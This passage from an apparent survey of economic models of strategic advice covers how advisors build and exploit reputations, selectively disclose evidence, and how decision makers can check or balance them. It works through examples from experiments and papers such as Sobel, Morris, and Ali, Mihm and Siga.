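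She tells the truth. Friends do the same, so he learns nothing about her from her accurate advice, and his belief is still 60 per cent when she deceives him. With these payoffs, an enemy waits to lie whenever the second decision matters more than twice as much as the first. If both decisions were worth 1, she would lie at once, because that would earn her 1.5 and waiting would earn her 1.

Accurate advice raises an advisor's reputation only if some enemies lie in the first round. Suppose the decision maker initially sees a 40 per cent chance that the advisor is not an enemy. If every enemy told the truth in the first round and lied in the second, accurate advice would leave his belief at 40 per cent. He would then ignore her in the second round, so an enemy would gain nothing by waiting to lie. In equilibrium, a third of enemies lie in the first round, and accurate advice raises his belief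 to 50 per cent, just enough to make following her worthwhile.

An advisor's concern for her reputation can leave the decision maker worse off. In the example that starts at 60 per cent, an enemy who waits gives him a 40 per cent chance of losing 10, an average loss of 4. An enemy who cared nothing for the future would lie about the small decision and reveal herself, and he would lose 0.4 on average. He would then guess in the second round and lose another 2 on average, for a total of 2.4 instead of 4.

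In a wartime example from Ettinger and Jehiel's *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (2021), the Germans took control of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept sending Moscow reports over its radios. Some of the early reports were accurate and important, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false one at a key moment. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study the management of intelligence sources, note that in equilibrium trust is typically built before it is exploited.

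The experiment by Ettinger and Jehiel has a key moment of this kind. Pairs of players stayed together for 20 rounds, and the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. In each round the advisor saw whether the state was 0 or 1 and sent a message. The decision maker then estimated the state, earning more for an accurate estimate, and learned the truth. One advisor in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people, who earned more when the decision maker's estimate was wrong. Decision makers knew that human advisors lied about half the time overall.

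About 28 per cent of human advisors told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. In equilibrium only 14 per cent would have done so, because decision makers who expected the lie would be wary. This strategy would also earn no more than lying earlier in equilibrium, but in the experiment it earned more than any other strategy that advisors used. Most decision makers who had not yet caught a lie showed no special caution in the fifth round.

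Ettinger and Jehiel explain this by supposing that three quarters of the players reason coarsely. A coarse decision maker assumes that a human advisor has the same one-half chance of lying in every round, and so would tell the truth four times in a row only one time in sixteen. After four true messages, the decision maker therefore raises his belief that he is facing the computer from 20 to 80 per cent, and sees only a 10 per cent risk of a lie in the fifth round. In equilibrium the risk would be about 35 per cent, and in the experiment it may have been as high as 50. He applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to the wrong theory of how people lie. Telling decision makers what the human advisors wanted made little difference in the first two games, though they learned something from further games.

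### When a lie can pass for a mistake

In the examples so far, the advisor knows the state for certain, so one false report exposes an enemy. In Bénabou and Laroque (1992), her information is sometimes wrong. According to Morris's summary in *Political Correctness* (2001), a dishonest advisor in their model sometimes tells the truth to invest in her reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

Suppose the advisor's information is right 75 per cent of the time and the decision maker again starts out 60 per cent sure that she is a friend. A friend will now be wrong a quarter of the time. The table shows what he should believe after one round, depending on how often enemies report the opposite of what they learned.

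| How often enemies lie | Belief if her advice proves right | Belief if it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 82% | 33% |
| Half the time | 69% | 43% |
| One time in ten | 62% | 56% |

After one failure by an enemy who always lies, the decision maker still sees a 33 per cent chance that she is trustworthy, down from 60 per cent. A quarter of the time her lie happens to be true, and her reputation rises. An enemy who lies one time in ten is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for an honest advisor. The decision maker would need about 170 rounds of typical results before his trust in her fell from 60 to 33 per cent. He will find her out eventually, but few advisors and clients make 170 decisions together.

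An advisor can also choose lies that no outcome could expose. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2021) gave each project manager three cards, each with an even chance of bearing a star. The manager announced a number of stars to an investor, who decided whether to invest. Both players then saw one of the cards, drawn at random, and the investment succeeded if it had a star. A manager who announced three stars was certain to be caught if they had none, and was caught a third of the time if they had two. But a manager with one star or none could safely announce two, because a hand with two stars could produce either kind of card.

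Over 92 per cent of managers lied at least once. When they met a new investor in every round, nearly all the liars told some lies that the drawn card could expose. When they kept the same investor, the riskiest lies almost disappeared, because investors often refused to invest again with a manager they had caught. Lies that no card could expose were as common as before, and investors did not punish them. Reputation changed which lies managers told much more than it increased honesty. Investors still earned more than in a version of the game where managers could not send messages, so the announcements carried some information.

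Many buyers know a seller only through a public score. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026), Arcaklioglu and Eksin model a seller of refurbished phones whose score is meant to show how often she is honest about the poor ones. Every honest admission enters the record, but a lie enters it only if someone detects it. If she lies about a share u of her poor phones, and the chance of detecting each lie is γ, her score settles at

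(1 − u) / (1 − u + γu).

In the main numerical case, 30 per cent of phones are good and 30 per cent of lies are discovered. A seller who lies about half of her poor phones scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.15), or 77 per cent, although she is honest about only half of them.

Out of 100 phones, this seller advertises 65 as good, but only 30 of them are. Buyers who take her score at face value think an advertised phone has a 65 per cent chance of being good, and in this case the share who buy equals that chance. She therefore sells about 42 phones, while a seller who never lied would sell the 30 good ones. Buyers who allowed for undetected lies would put the chance at 46 per cent and buy 30 phones, so she would gain nothing by lying. Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that in the limit where the score adjusts slowly, the seller's whole benefit from managing it comes from buyers who don't allow for undetected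 lies.

In their model, she also gains nothing by building up her score and then running it down. The cycle returns the score to where it started, so rebuilding it cancels whatever she gained by running it down. She does better by lying at a steady rate. This differs from Sobel's pattern because every phone in the model matters equally. When demand is seasonal, cycles become profitable again because she can be honest in the quiet months and lie in the busy ones.

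### When an honest report looks biased

In Sobel's model, an enemy wants the decision maker to be wrong, so a friend never damages her reputation by telling the truth. Morris instead studies an advisor who may be biased towards one action. An honest advisor may then suppress what she has found because reporting it could make her look biased.

Suppose a physician at the hospital assesses one new treatment this year and a second one next year. Each treatment has a 50 per cent chance of working, and her assessment is right 75 per cent of the time. She tells the director either "it works" or "it does not", and he sets spending on the treatment on a scale from 0 to 1. The best level is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it does not, so he does best to set spending equal to the probability that the treatment works. He thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she shares his aims. If she does not,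 she wants him to spend as much as possible on any treatment. After each decision, he learns whether the treatment worked.

Next year is the last, so an honest physician will report what she finds and a biased one will say "it works" whatever she finds. Hearing "it works" would raise the director's spending to 0.75 if he were sure the physician was honest, but only to 0.61 at his present level of trust. Both kinds of physician therefore want him to think they are honest.

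Now suppose that an honest physician also tells the truth this year. A biased one who cares equally about both years still says "it works" every time. The director's belief that his physician is honest then changes from 60 per cent as follows:

| What she says | If the treatment works | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| "It works" | 53% | 27% |
| "It does not" | 100% | 100% |

An honest physician who has found that the treatment works must decide whether to tell the decision maker. He will trust her somewhat less if she says it works, even when she is right. She can gain his complete trust by saying it does not work, even when that is wrong. Morris measures loss as the squared distance between the decision maker's action and the best one. Hiding her finding would raise this year's expected loss by 0.23, while reporting it would raise next year's by 0.015 because of the damage to her reputation.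 She therefore tells the truth unless next year's decision is more than about 15 times as important as this year's.

Beyond that point, no equilibrium exists in which she always tells the truth. In some equilibria she tells the truth only part of the time, and hiding good findings strengthens the temptation to hide them. The more often unbiased physicians falsely say "it does not", the more strongly "it works" suggests that a physician is biased. The director also learns less from either answer and responds less to it, so a false "it does not" does less harm to this year's decision. Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough, the advisor conveys no information in the first round.

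The honest advisor in this model wants only good decisions. She hides the truth now so that the decision maker will believe her later, when it matters more. Morris's example is a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. She recommends it anyway, because opposing it would make her look racist and weaken her advice on other policies.

In Morris's model, an advisor's concern for reputation affects the decision maker in three ways. A biased advisor may moderate her advice (the *discipline effect*), and the decision maker may learn which kind of advisor he has (the *sorting effect*). Both help him. Honest advisors may also suppress what they know (the *political correctness effect*), which hurts him. Any of the three effects can dominate. If the first decision matters more to him than the second, there is an equilibrium in which honest advisors always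 tell the truth, and he gains from being able to track advisors' reputations. If the second decision matters so much that no advisor conveys any information in the first round, the discipline and sorting effects also disappear, because there is no informative advice to moderate or learn from.

The direction of the suspected bias is not always clear. Chen and Ishida (2014) find that in some circumstances unbiased experts deliberately take an unpopular position for the sake of their reputations. A blunt advisor may therefore be managing her image too, just like a tactful one.

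### Evidence she can prove but would rather not show

Morris notes that the advisor would still report honestly if she could prove afterwards what she had learned. But Orzach (2025), in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, shows that verifiable evidence does not always solve the problem, because merely having it can look suspicious.

Suppose half of all physicians are biased in favour of the treatment. Biased physicians look harder for proof that it works, so they have conclusive evidence about it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for unbiased ones. If every physician disclosed her evidence, the director's belief that a physician was unbiased would fall from 50 to 33 per cent when she produced evidence and rise to 64 per cent when she produced none. A physician who cares enough about her reputation therefore withholds her evidence. Orzach gives an example in which both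 kinds of advisor hide proof of a good state, although they and the decision maker would all prefer that he act on it.

Caring about future trust has the opposite effect when unbiased advisors are more likely to have evidence. If the two percentages were swapped, producing evidence would raise the director's belief that the advisor is unbiased to 67 per cent, and silence would lower it to 36. If reputation matters enough, even biased advisors then disclose everything. Orzach proves that, without commitment, this is the only case in which the decision maker can do as well as if he had all the evidence himself.

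An advisor who stays silent looks suspicious in Dye's model but respectable in Orzach's first case, where the decision maker learns least from the advisors who most want him to think well of them. Orzach cites surveys in which nearly two thirds of psychology professors said scholars could not mention some empirically supported conclusions without being punished. The surveys fit the theory, but they measure what professors expect, and professors could fear punishment for reasons other than a fear of seeming biased.

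### How people respond to suspected bias

Suspicion of bias can distort honest advice even in a single meeting, if the decision maker is free to walk away. *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* (Chung and Harbaugh, 2019) studies a salesperson who knows which of two products is good. The customer can buy either product or neither, and the salesperson earns a commission only if the customer buys. The customer's alternative to buying is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and the value of the good product.

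Suppose an advisor earns one and a half times as much commission on product A as on product B, and her customer knows this. Each product is equally likely to be the good one. If she always recommended A, he would learn nothing from her. In equilibrium, she recommends A whenever A is good and half the time when B is good. Her recommendation of A is then right two thirds of the time, and he accepts it two thirds of the time. He always accepts a recommendation of B. Her average commission is the same whichever product she recommends, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.

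Next suppose that the customer only suspects a higher commission on A, and that this salesperson earns the same on both. She cares only about making a sale, and he is more likely to accept B, so she has a reason to recommend B even when A is better. In the laboratory, when decision makers were unsure of the expert's incentives, unbiased experts made the opposite recommendation from biased ones. Decision makers discounted this advice too little, perhaps because they did not expect an unbiased person to distort anything. When they knew about a bias, they discounted the advice slightly more than they needed to.

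Chung and Harbaugh allow for differences in how much people dislike lying, so their theory predicts the direction of each change but not its size. Unlike Morris's honest physician, their unbiased experts still want to make a sale, and the customer loses when these experts avoid looking biased.

Decision makers may doubt an advisor's knowledge as well as her motives. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities first advised the public against wearing masks, then recommended them a few months later. In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) argue that an expert looks ignorant if she changes her advice and biased if she never does. Earlier models could not include this dilemma because the state of the world changed from round to round, which was enough to explain a change of advice.

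In the experiment, a hidden pot was either blue or red and stayed the same throughout. Each round, the advisor drew balls from the pot, each of which matched its colour with probability 3/5, and recommended a colour. The decision maker then guessed the pot's colour. The advisor was either unbiased or earned money whenever he guessed one particular colour, which was equally likely to be blue or red. In some treatments, the decision maker also drew balls, but fewer than the advisor did.

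If the decision maker has drawn no balls himself, he should always follow the advisor, even when he suspects she is biased. Suppose that half of advisors are unbiased and a quarter are biased each way. A blue-biased advisor always says "blue", while an unbiased one has a one-half chance of saying "blue" in every round if the pot is blue, and no chance if it is red. After an unbroken run of "blue", the chance that she is unbiased falls to one third, but the chance that the pot is blue is two thirds. He should still follow her advice, because a run of "blue" is evidence for a blue pot if she is unbiased and is not evidence either way if she is biased. Only his own evidence could justify a different guess. For example, if he had drawn two more red balls than blue, the odds would shift towards red by a factor of (0.6 / 0.4)², or 2.25. This outweighs the 2 to 1 odds on blue, so he should guess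 red.

People with no evidence of their own followed the advice only about 75 per cent of the time. They followed it less after the advisor changed her mind or gave the same advice for many rounds. Following it less after a change of mind is especially hard to justify, because in the predicted equilibrium a biased advisor never changes her advice, so a change proves that she is unbiased. A change also suggests that her evidence is fairly evenly balanced, but the decision maker had no better information.

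Giving decision makers their own evidence did not make their guesses worse, and it helped them reject wrong advice. They were more willing to follow an automated advisor than a human one, and were less put off when it changed or repeated its advice. Kamijo and colleagues programmed the automated advisor to follow the theory, so some of the extra trust may have been a reasonable response to more predictable advice.

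### Competing for attention

An advisor may care about being trusted only because she wants to be chosen over a rival. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) models two advisors who see the same evidence about a lottery that ends in black or white. Each states how likely black is, and the client bets according to the advice of the one he has chosen. After the draw, he multiplies each advisor's weight by the square of the probability she gave to the colour drawn, then rescales the two weights to add up to 1. For the next round, he chooses the advisor with the greater weight.

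An honest advisor whom the client has passed over can never recover if her rival is honest too. They always say the same thing, so their weights never change. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the evidence gives black a 60 per cent chance. If the second advisor announces that white is certain, she loses all her influence when black wins. But white wins 40 per cent of the time, and her weight then rises to

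0.2 / (0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2) = 0.61,

which makes her the client's choice. Once he has chosen her, she does best to stay close to the evidence, since she no longer needs to stand out.

Kurvers and colleagues tested a milder version of this strategy in seven preregistered experiments with 802 participants, who chose between two programmed advisors over 20 rounds. One advisor was always honest. The other was honest when chosen, but when not chosen it contradicted weak evidence with moderate confidence. It gained more influence than the honest advisor among individuals, in groups that voted anonymously and in groups that discussed their choice. Its advice was never more likely to be right than the honest advisor's, so accuracy alone gave participants no reason to prefer it.

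The client lost little by choosing her, because she then told him the truth. His earlier mistake was to credit her for a lucky contradiction without asking what evidence had justified it. The theory takes his rule as fixed and describes how an advisor can best exploit it. If a client saw the evidence afterwards and judged each forecast against it rather than against the draw, the contrarian would have no advantage.

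### When can reputation take the place of commitment?

The surgeon with a hundred trials and the director would both gain if she could commit to showing him a representative trial. If they meet every year, she might follow that rule even without a commitment, because she wants to keep his trust.

Take the case with normal noise in which she would spend 1 more than he would. If he expects a representative trial, she can show one that is too high by 1 and get the spending she wants, which reduces her loss this year by about 1. Suppose he then learns the true effect. A representative trial would have been within a few hundredths of it, so he can tell what she has done. From then on he expects biased evidence, and she is back in the equilibrium without commitment, where her loss is higher by about 0.18 every year. If she values each year at a fraction d of the year before, honesty pays when

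0.18 × d / (1 − d) ≥ 1,

which means that d must be at least 0.85. Reputation can then do the work of commitment.

It fails if she is less patient than that, and in other circumstances she may need to be much more patient. If he discovers the true effect only half the time, d must be at least 0.92. If this year's decision matters ten times as much as a normal one, d must be at least 0.98, which is the problem Sobel described. If he never learns the true effect, or if both of them know which year will be the last, no amount of patience is enough.

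The prosecutor's kind of commitment is harder to replace with reputation. Her best rule was to show an incriminating item for three out of seven innocent defendants. When the judge later learns that one of these defendants was innocent, he cannot tell whether she followed the rule. He would have to look at how often this happens over many cases. The literature is divided on how far reputation can help. *Persuasion in the Long Run* (Ko, 2025) cites work by Best and Quigley in which an advisor without commitment achieves the same outcome as one with it, if decision makers receive only coarse feedback about her past messages. Arcaklioglu and Eksin cite a finding that long-run reputation generally cannot replace commitment completely.

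In Ko's own model, an advisor who commits may still need to worry about trust. A seller commits to a quality test, but buyers suspect that the results are meaningless. They compare how well past sales fit with informative results and with meaningless ones, and stop believing in the test once the meaningless ones fit better by some factor.

Suppose the test works like the prosecutor's investigation, so 30 per cent of products are good, buyers buy the 60 per cent that pass, and half of those are bad. If the test were uninformative, 70 per cent of the products bought would be bad. Each bad purchase therefore multiplies the odds of the sceptical explanation by 1.4, and each good one multiplies them by 0.6.

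If buyers stop trusting the test as soon as the sceptical explanation fits, say, 1.3 times better, a bad first purchase is enough to lose them. The first purchase is bad half the time, and later runs of bad luck raise the seller's overall risk of losing buyers' trust to at least 56 per cent. The loss is permanent, because buyers who have stopped buying see no new evidence that could change their minds. With a test that passed only good products, the seller would sell just 30 per cent of her products, but no buyer would be disappointed. A patient seller does better with that test, though she could use the less informative one if buyers were slower to lose trust.

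The examples so far depend on the decision maker learning the outcome. Buhai (2025), in *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks*, instead considers a record of what advisors did with their evidence. An organisation opens a compliance file whose contents are sealed. Everyone can see that the file exists, who holds it and when the holder reviews it. At each review, the holder can keep the file, pass it on or release it.

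Suppose the file contains a score for the treatment, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. At the first review, the advisor would release any score above 0.6. If she keeps the file, the director learns that the score is lower, and his estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If she would release any score above 0.4 at the next review and again keeps the file, his estimate falls to 0.2. He learns nothing new from the delay between reviews. If he did not know the review dates, he could not tell whether she had withheld the file or had not yet looked at it. In Dye's model, an advisor who withholds evidence can appear to have none, but here the public record rules out that explanation.

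Buhai separates what the director learns about the file from what he learns about its holder. If she keeps the file, he can narrow down what it contains, while a separate audit of her conduct changes her reputation and affects her future influence and assignments. The arrangement requires someone other than the holder to keep an accurate log, but it does not require the director to believe that she is honest.

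## What can a decision maker do to obtain evidence he can trust?

A log kept by someone else is one protection against an advisor who may be withholding evidence. The decision maker can also distrust her, but that can leave both of them much worse off, and Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) work out by how much in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*. In their model the advisor chooses a proposal rather than evidence, but the decision maker still has to ask why she chose it.

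### What distrust costs

Suppose the consultant has eight workable plans for a wound clinic and brings the director one to approve or reject. If he rejects it, nothing changes and both get 0. A plan is worth x to the consultant and 2 − x to the director. Each plan's x is drawn independently from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so small values are more common than large ones. A plan picked at random is worth 1 to each of them on average, and 86 per cent of plans benefit both. The director has a 25 per cent chance of working out what the consultant's plan is worth. Otherwise he knows only that she chose it.

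In the only equilibrium, the advisor proposes a plan that benefits both her and the decision maker in about 84 per cent of cases, but only 34 per cent of her proposals pass.

To see why, suppose he approved every plan he could not evaluate. A harmful plan would then pass 75 per cent of the time, so she would propose one whenever it was worth at least a third more to her than her best alternative that benefits both. This would happen often enough that he would lose on average, so he should not approve all the plans he cannot evaluate. But if he rejected them all, no harmful plan would pass, so she would stop proposing them and he should start approving. In equilibrium he approves 17 per cent of the plans he cannot evaluate. A plan that benefits both then passes 38 per cent of the time and a harmful one 13 per cent, so she proposes a harmful plan only if it is worth at least about three times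 as much to her as the best plan that benefits both.

The 16 per cent of proposals that harm the decision maker do so much damage because they are extreme. Each leaves him about 2.5 worse off on average, while each of the others leaves him only about 0.5 better off, because the advisor picks the plan she likes best among those that benefit both of them. The gains and losses cancel out, so he is indifferent about any plan he cannot evaluate.

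Both would do better if somebody drew the plan at random:

| How the plan is chosen | Her average payoff | His average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses freely | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| At random | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| She can commit to plans that benefit both | 1.47 | 0.53 |

When the plan is chosen at random, the decision maker no longer has to wonder why he is seeing that one. He approves whenever he cannot evaluate the plan, and the advisor gains more from these extra approvals than she loses by giving up the choice of plan.

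Ali and colleagues illustrate the trap with the US Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, when critics suspected that Woodrow Wilson had drafted one article to shift authority from Congress to the executive. The senators also objected to the treaty's substance, so the case does not test the theory. The advantage of random choice also does not carry over directly to evidence. Although a random plan is good for the director on average, he can learn less from a random trial than from the best of several, as the earlier comparison with normally distributed noise showed.

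A remedy that does carry over is to make the decision maker better at evaluating what he sees. If the director's chance of understanding the plan doubled to 50 per cent, the approval rate and both payoffs would double too. The advisor would not behave any better, but the director would approve more of the plans he couldn't evaluate, because she would face a greater risk of being caught with a harmful one. The advisor keeps gaining until the director's chance of understanding reaches about two thirds. Above that, he already approves everything he cannot evaluate, so understanding more plans only lets him stop more of her harmful ones. Ali and colleagues suggest that the advisor's gain is one reason lobbyists spend so much on educating regulators.

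### Limiting what she may choose from

If the decision maker distrusts the advisor because she is free to choose her evidence, a rule could limit that freedom. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, study an advisor who can verifiably disclose some of her information but not all of it. They show that under certain circumstances, rules that limit her discretion make her disclosures more informative.

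In the selection model's example of trial grades, whether the director should limit the consultant's choice may depend on how many trials she has. When she can choose any one of fifty trials to show him, informativeness is 0.05. It rises to 0.48 if he names one trial before anybody knows the results, and to 0.59 if he names four and lets her show the best, so some discretion is better for him than none. If she has only four trials to begin with, he should let her choose among them, because naming one for her would lower informativeness from 0.59 to 0.48.

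The rule must restrict which items the advisor can show. Requiring her to show a certain number of items does little to stop her from picking favourable ones, as the results of the simulated disclosure mandate showed. Somebody must also set the restriction before she knows the results, and she must not be able to arrange for the required item to be favourable. A rule that favoured the earliest results would have failed with the energy-saving programme described earlier, because its sponsor started at the most promising sites.

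A decision maker can also limit the advisor's discretion by requiring several options instead of one. Bodies that nominate judges must often put forward several candidates, and US federal hiring long followed a "rule of three". In the model of Ali and colleagues, a decision maker who can never evaluate a plan would approve a single proposal only if the advisor had at most three plans to choose from. If she had to offer two and he picked one blindly, he would approve even if she had up to six plans, because her second favourite is less extreme than her favourite.

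With eight plans and a 25 per cent chance that he can evaluate them, the same requirement works against her. She can now pair one plan that benefits both with one that benefits only her. If he can evaluate them, he takes the one that benefits both. If he can't, he rejects both because he might pick the one that benefits only her. The approval rate falls from 34 per cent to about 25 per cent. He still does slightly better than with a single proposal, because he finds a good plan more often when he can evaluate them. An advisor with a very large number of plans would have to offer at least 37 per cent to win his approval when he cannot evaluate them.

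### Checking one claim out of several

A decision maker who can check only part of what he hears must choose which part to check. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a speaker who makes claims about two facts and a listener who can verify only one of them. The listener wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and the speaker wants acceptance whatever the facts are.

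Suppose the treatment has one score for healing and another for safety, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the hospital should adopt it if they add up to at least 1. If the director always checks the healing score and adopts the treatment when that score is at least 1/2, he will be wrong a quarter of the time. He could instead let the consultant choose which score he checks. She would always choose the higher one, so he would still be wrong a quarter of the time if he kept the threshold at 1/2. If he raised it to 2/3, he would be wrong only a sixth of the time.

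No rule can do better than that in this example. Consider three treatments:

| Treatment | Healing | Safety | Should he adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | No |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.6 | No |

The second treatment's advocate could prove anything about healing that the first's could, and the third's could prove anything about safety that the first's could. The director's chances of a mistake on the three treatments must therefore add up to at least 1, whatever rule he uses. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the *L-principle*, because the three cases form an L when plotted on a grid. They sort half of all possible treatments into groups of three like this one. The director must be wrong about at least a third of that half, and so about at least a sixth of all treatments.

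A high bar works when each fact counts in the request's favour by itself, but sometimes one fact alone means nothing. Suppose a lawyer argues that a judge should release her client because two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one witness. Learning what one of them said does not tell him whether the other agreed. He should ask the lawyer to state what each witness said, then pick one witness at random to investigate and release the client if the lawyer reported that testimony correctly. If the witnesses agree, she has to misstate what one of them said, and he has an even chance of catching her. With ten equally likely stories for each witness, he makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time. Without random checks, his error rate would be at least 9 per cent.

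The listener does not need to promise to follow the best rule. Glazer and Rubinstein show that the speaker has an optimal strategy to which the listener's best response is to follow that rule anyway. Similarly, a decision maker in an evidence game gains nothing from commitment.

However, their listener's check is always accurate, and the facts are fixed before he chooses his rule. An advisor who can design her evidence may change it in response to checking. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) presents a model in which the advisor does best to send less informative public signals when verification is easier. In other models, easier learning has the opposite effect, so whether a decision maker gains from easier checks depends on what else the advisor can change.

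### Hearing from the other side

He could also leave the checking to someone with a reason to do it. A consultant from a rival manufacturer, for example, will gladly show the director the trials that the first consultant left out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the conventional wisdom that such competition brings out all the relevant information.

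Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between advisors may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and the advisors' preferences, because his scepticism can then get the evidence out of a single advisor. If he is unsophisticated or poorly informed, and so most needs help, competition is not generally enough. Competition does work, under a condition Gentzkow and Kamenica restate, if whatever the truth is, some advisor wants the decision maker to know it. Two manufacturers with directly opposed interests meet this condition, since any false belief that helps one hurts the other. Two consultants who both earn a fee when the hospital buys something don't meet it, because both want the hospital to buy.

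Each side must also have the evidence to correct the other. If only the manufacturer has seen its forty trials, the rival cannot expose the bad ones. In the favourable case Vaccari (2023) describes, the advisors are well informed and would lose too much by misreporting.

The advisors must also be allowed to show enough evidence to answer each other. Suppose both consultants have all forty trials but may show only one each. One will show an A if she can, and the other a D. Under the grade chances used earlier, the forty trials include at least one A and one D about 98.5 per cent of the time whether or not the treatment works, so the director learns almost nothing from hearing both sides.

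*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) proposes a way to divide an audience's attention between two sides that select evidence in opposite directions, so that their biases cancel out. Suppose each of two research organisations has 100 studies of a policy. In each set, 20 studies estimate the policy's effect at 9 and 80 estimate it at 4, so the true average is 5. One organisation wants a high estimate and releases only its 9s, while the other releases only its 4s. If both get equal space to fill as they like, the audience sees as many 9s as 4s and arrives at an estimate of 6.5.

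Now suppose a panel gives every study its own space in advance, and that space stays empty if the owner withholds the study. The first organisation fills 20 of its spaces with 9s and the second fills 80 with 4s. The average of what the audience sees is

(20 × 9 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 5,

which is correct. The sides had equal opportunities but spoke unequal amounts, and a rare finding carried only the weight of a rare finding. If an organisation can move the weight of a withheld study to a favourable one, even in part, the two sides stop selecting around the same point and the balance suffers.

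Cao and Sun assume that the audience simply averages what it sees. Real decision makers correct for selection to some extent, so they might adjust a record that no longer needs it. Even when the average of the studies shown is right, it is less precise than the average of all the studies. The scheme also needs a panel that can settle the list of studies before the results are known and stop either side from adding duplicates.

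### Questioning the advisor

Courts let each side question the other's witnesses. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", though other lawyers have worried that it makes truthful witnesses look like liars. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models it as a test of whether a party has withheld evidence. The cross-examiner designs the test, within limits, to make the other party fail as often as possible.

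A simplified case shows why cross-examination need not help the court. Suppose 100 plaintiffs produce favourable evidence. Seventy are in the right, and the other 30 are hiding evidence that would defeat them. Without cross-examination, the court finds for all 100 and makes 30 mistakes. A skilled cross-examiner will ask questions that trip up as many plaintiffs as possible, honest or not, provided that failing still gives the court enough reason to find against them. Suppose 24 dishonest plaintiffs and 24 honest ones fail. A plaintiff who fails is then equally likely to be honest or dishonest, and the court, which resolves ties for the defendant, finds against all 48. It now wrongs 24 honest plaintiffs and still believes six dishonest ones, so it again makes 30 mistakes. The defence lawyer has chosen questions to win as many cases as possible, just as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor chose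 an investigation to win as many convictions as possible.

Fluet and Lanzi find that cross-examination alone tends to make verdicts less accurate, because plaintiffs who expect a rough cross-examination have less reason to spend money on gathering evidence. The court then has less evidence to work with.

Fluet and Lanzi's remedy is redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer asks further questions after cross-examination. The lawyer will try to rehabilitate every plaintiff who failed cross-examination, and this will help more honest plaintiffs than dishonest ones. If she rescued 15 of the 24 honest plaintiffs who failed and five of the 24 dishonest ones, the court's mistakes would fall from 30 to 20. In the model, the court learns as much from the two rounds of questions as the limits on questioning allow. But plaintiffs still have less reason to gather evidence than they would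 without any questioning, so verdicts can be more or less accurate overall. Fluet and Lanzi note that there is little empirical evidence on how well either kind of examination works.

### Telling him who pays her

Regulators often require advisors to disclose their conflicts of interest. A decision maker who learns that the consultant earns a fee for each adoption should discount the evidence she shows him, and this should protect him.

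In a well-known experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), disclosing advisors' conflicts of interest made their advice more biased. People estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisors who had seen the jars more closely, and some advisors earned more when the estimates were high. *An offer you can refuse* (Kartal and Tremewan, 2016) sets out two explanations that Loewenstein and co-workers have given for results of this kind. The first is strategic, in that an advisor who expects the listener to discount her advice exaggerates more to make up for it. Suppose a jar is worth $10, she would normally suggest $14, and a warned listener takes $2 off. If she suggests $18 instead, he estimates $16, which is further from the truth than if he had not been warned. The second is *moral licensing*, which means that she may feel freer to mislead him once she has warned him.

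Ismayilov and Potters, in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither helps nor hurts*, looked for both mechanisms by measuring how advisors expected decision makers to react, and found neither. Advisors did not expect a drastic reaction to disclosure, so they had little reason to exaggerate more, and they did not find deception more acceptable after disclosure. Deceptive advice and mistrust were as common with disclosure as without it.

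The two results are compatible if disclosure does harm only when advisors expect their advice to be heavily discounted or feel released from a duty. The results may also differ because the researchers measured different things. An advisor who suggests a sum of money can respond to disclosure by exaggerating more, and counting how often advice is deceptive would not show this change.

In both experiments, the advisor could not avoid her conflict of interest, even when it was disclosed. Kartal and Tremewan study an advisor who can. She knows which of two policies is better. A third party offers to pay her, and if she accepts, she must recommend the policy it prefers. When the payment is secret, she always accepts in equilibrium and her recommendation is worthless. When the decision maker can see whether she accepted, there is a second equilibrium in which she refuses the money and tells the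 truth, and he believes her. This equilibrium depends on his distrust of paid advice. If she took the money and recommended the third party's policy, he would choose the other one.

The experiment partly supported this. Compulsory transparency led to more accurate decisions than secrecy when the third party's policy was wrong, and did not change accuracy when it was right. More advisors refused the third party's money, even when its policy was right, apparently to show that they were honest. The benefit faded as advisors learned that most decision makers did not hold the payment against them. The evidence of a benefit was much weaker when advisors could choose whether to reveal the payment. Kartal and Tremewan mention that disclosure also helped in an experiment by Sah and Loewenstein, where advisors could likewise refuse the conflict of interest.

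A decision maker who avoids conflicted advisors altogether may miss useful evidence, because an advisor who disagrees with him may work harder to find evidence that would change his mind. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) and several earlier models, disagreement can motivate people to gather information.

### When the report may have been tampered with

The decision maker could rely on an institution that is supposed to be independent of the advisor, instead of learning her motives. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study what happens when that independence is uncertain.

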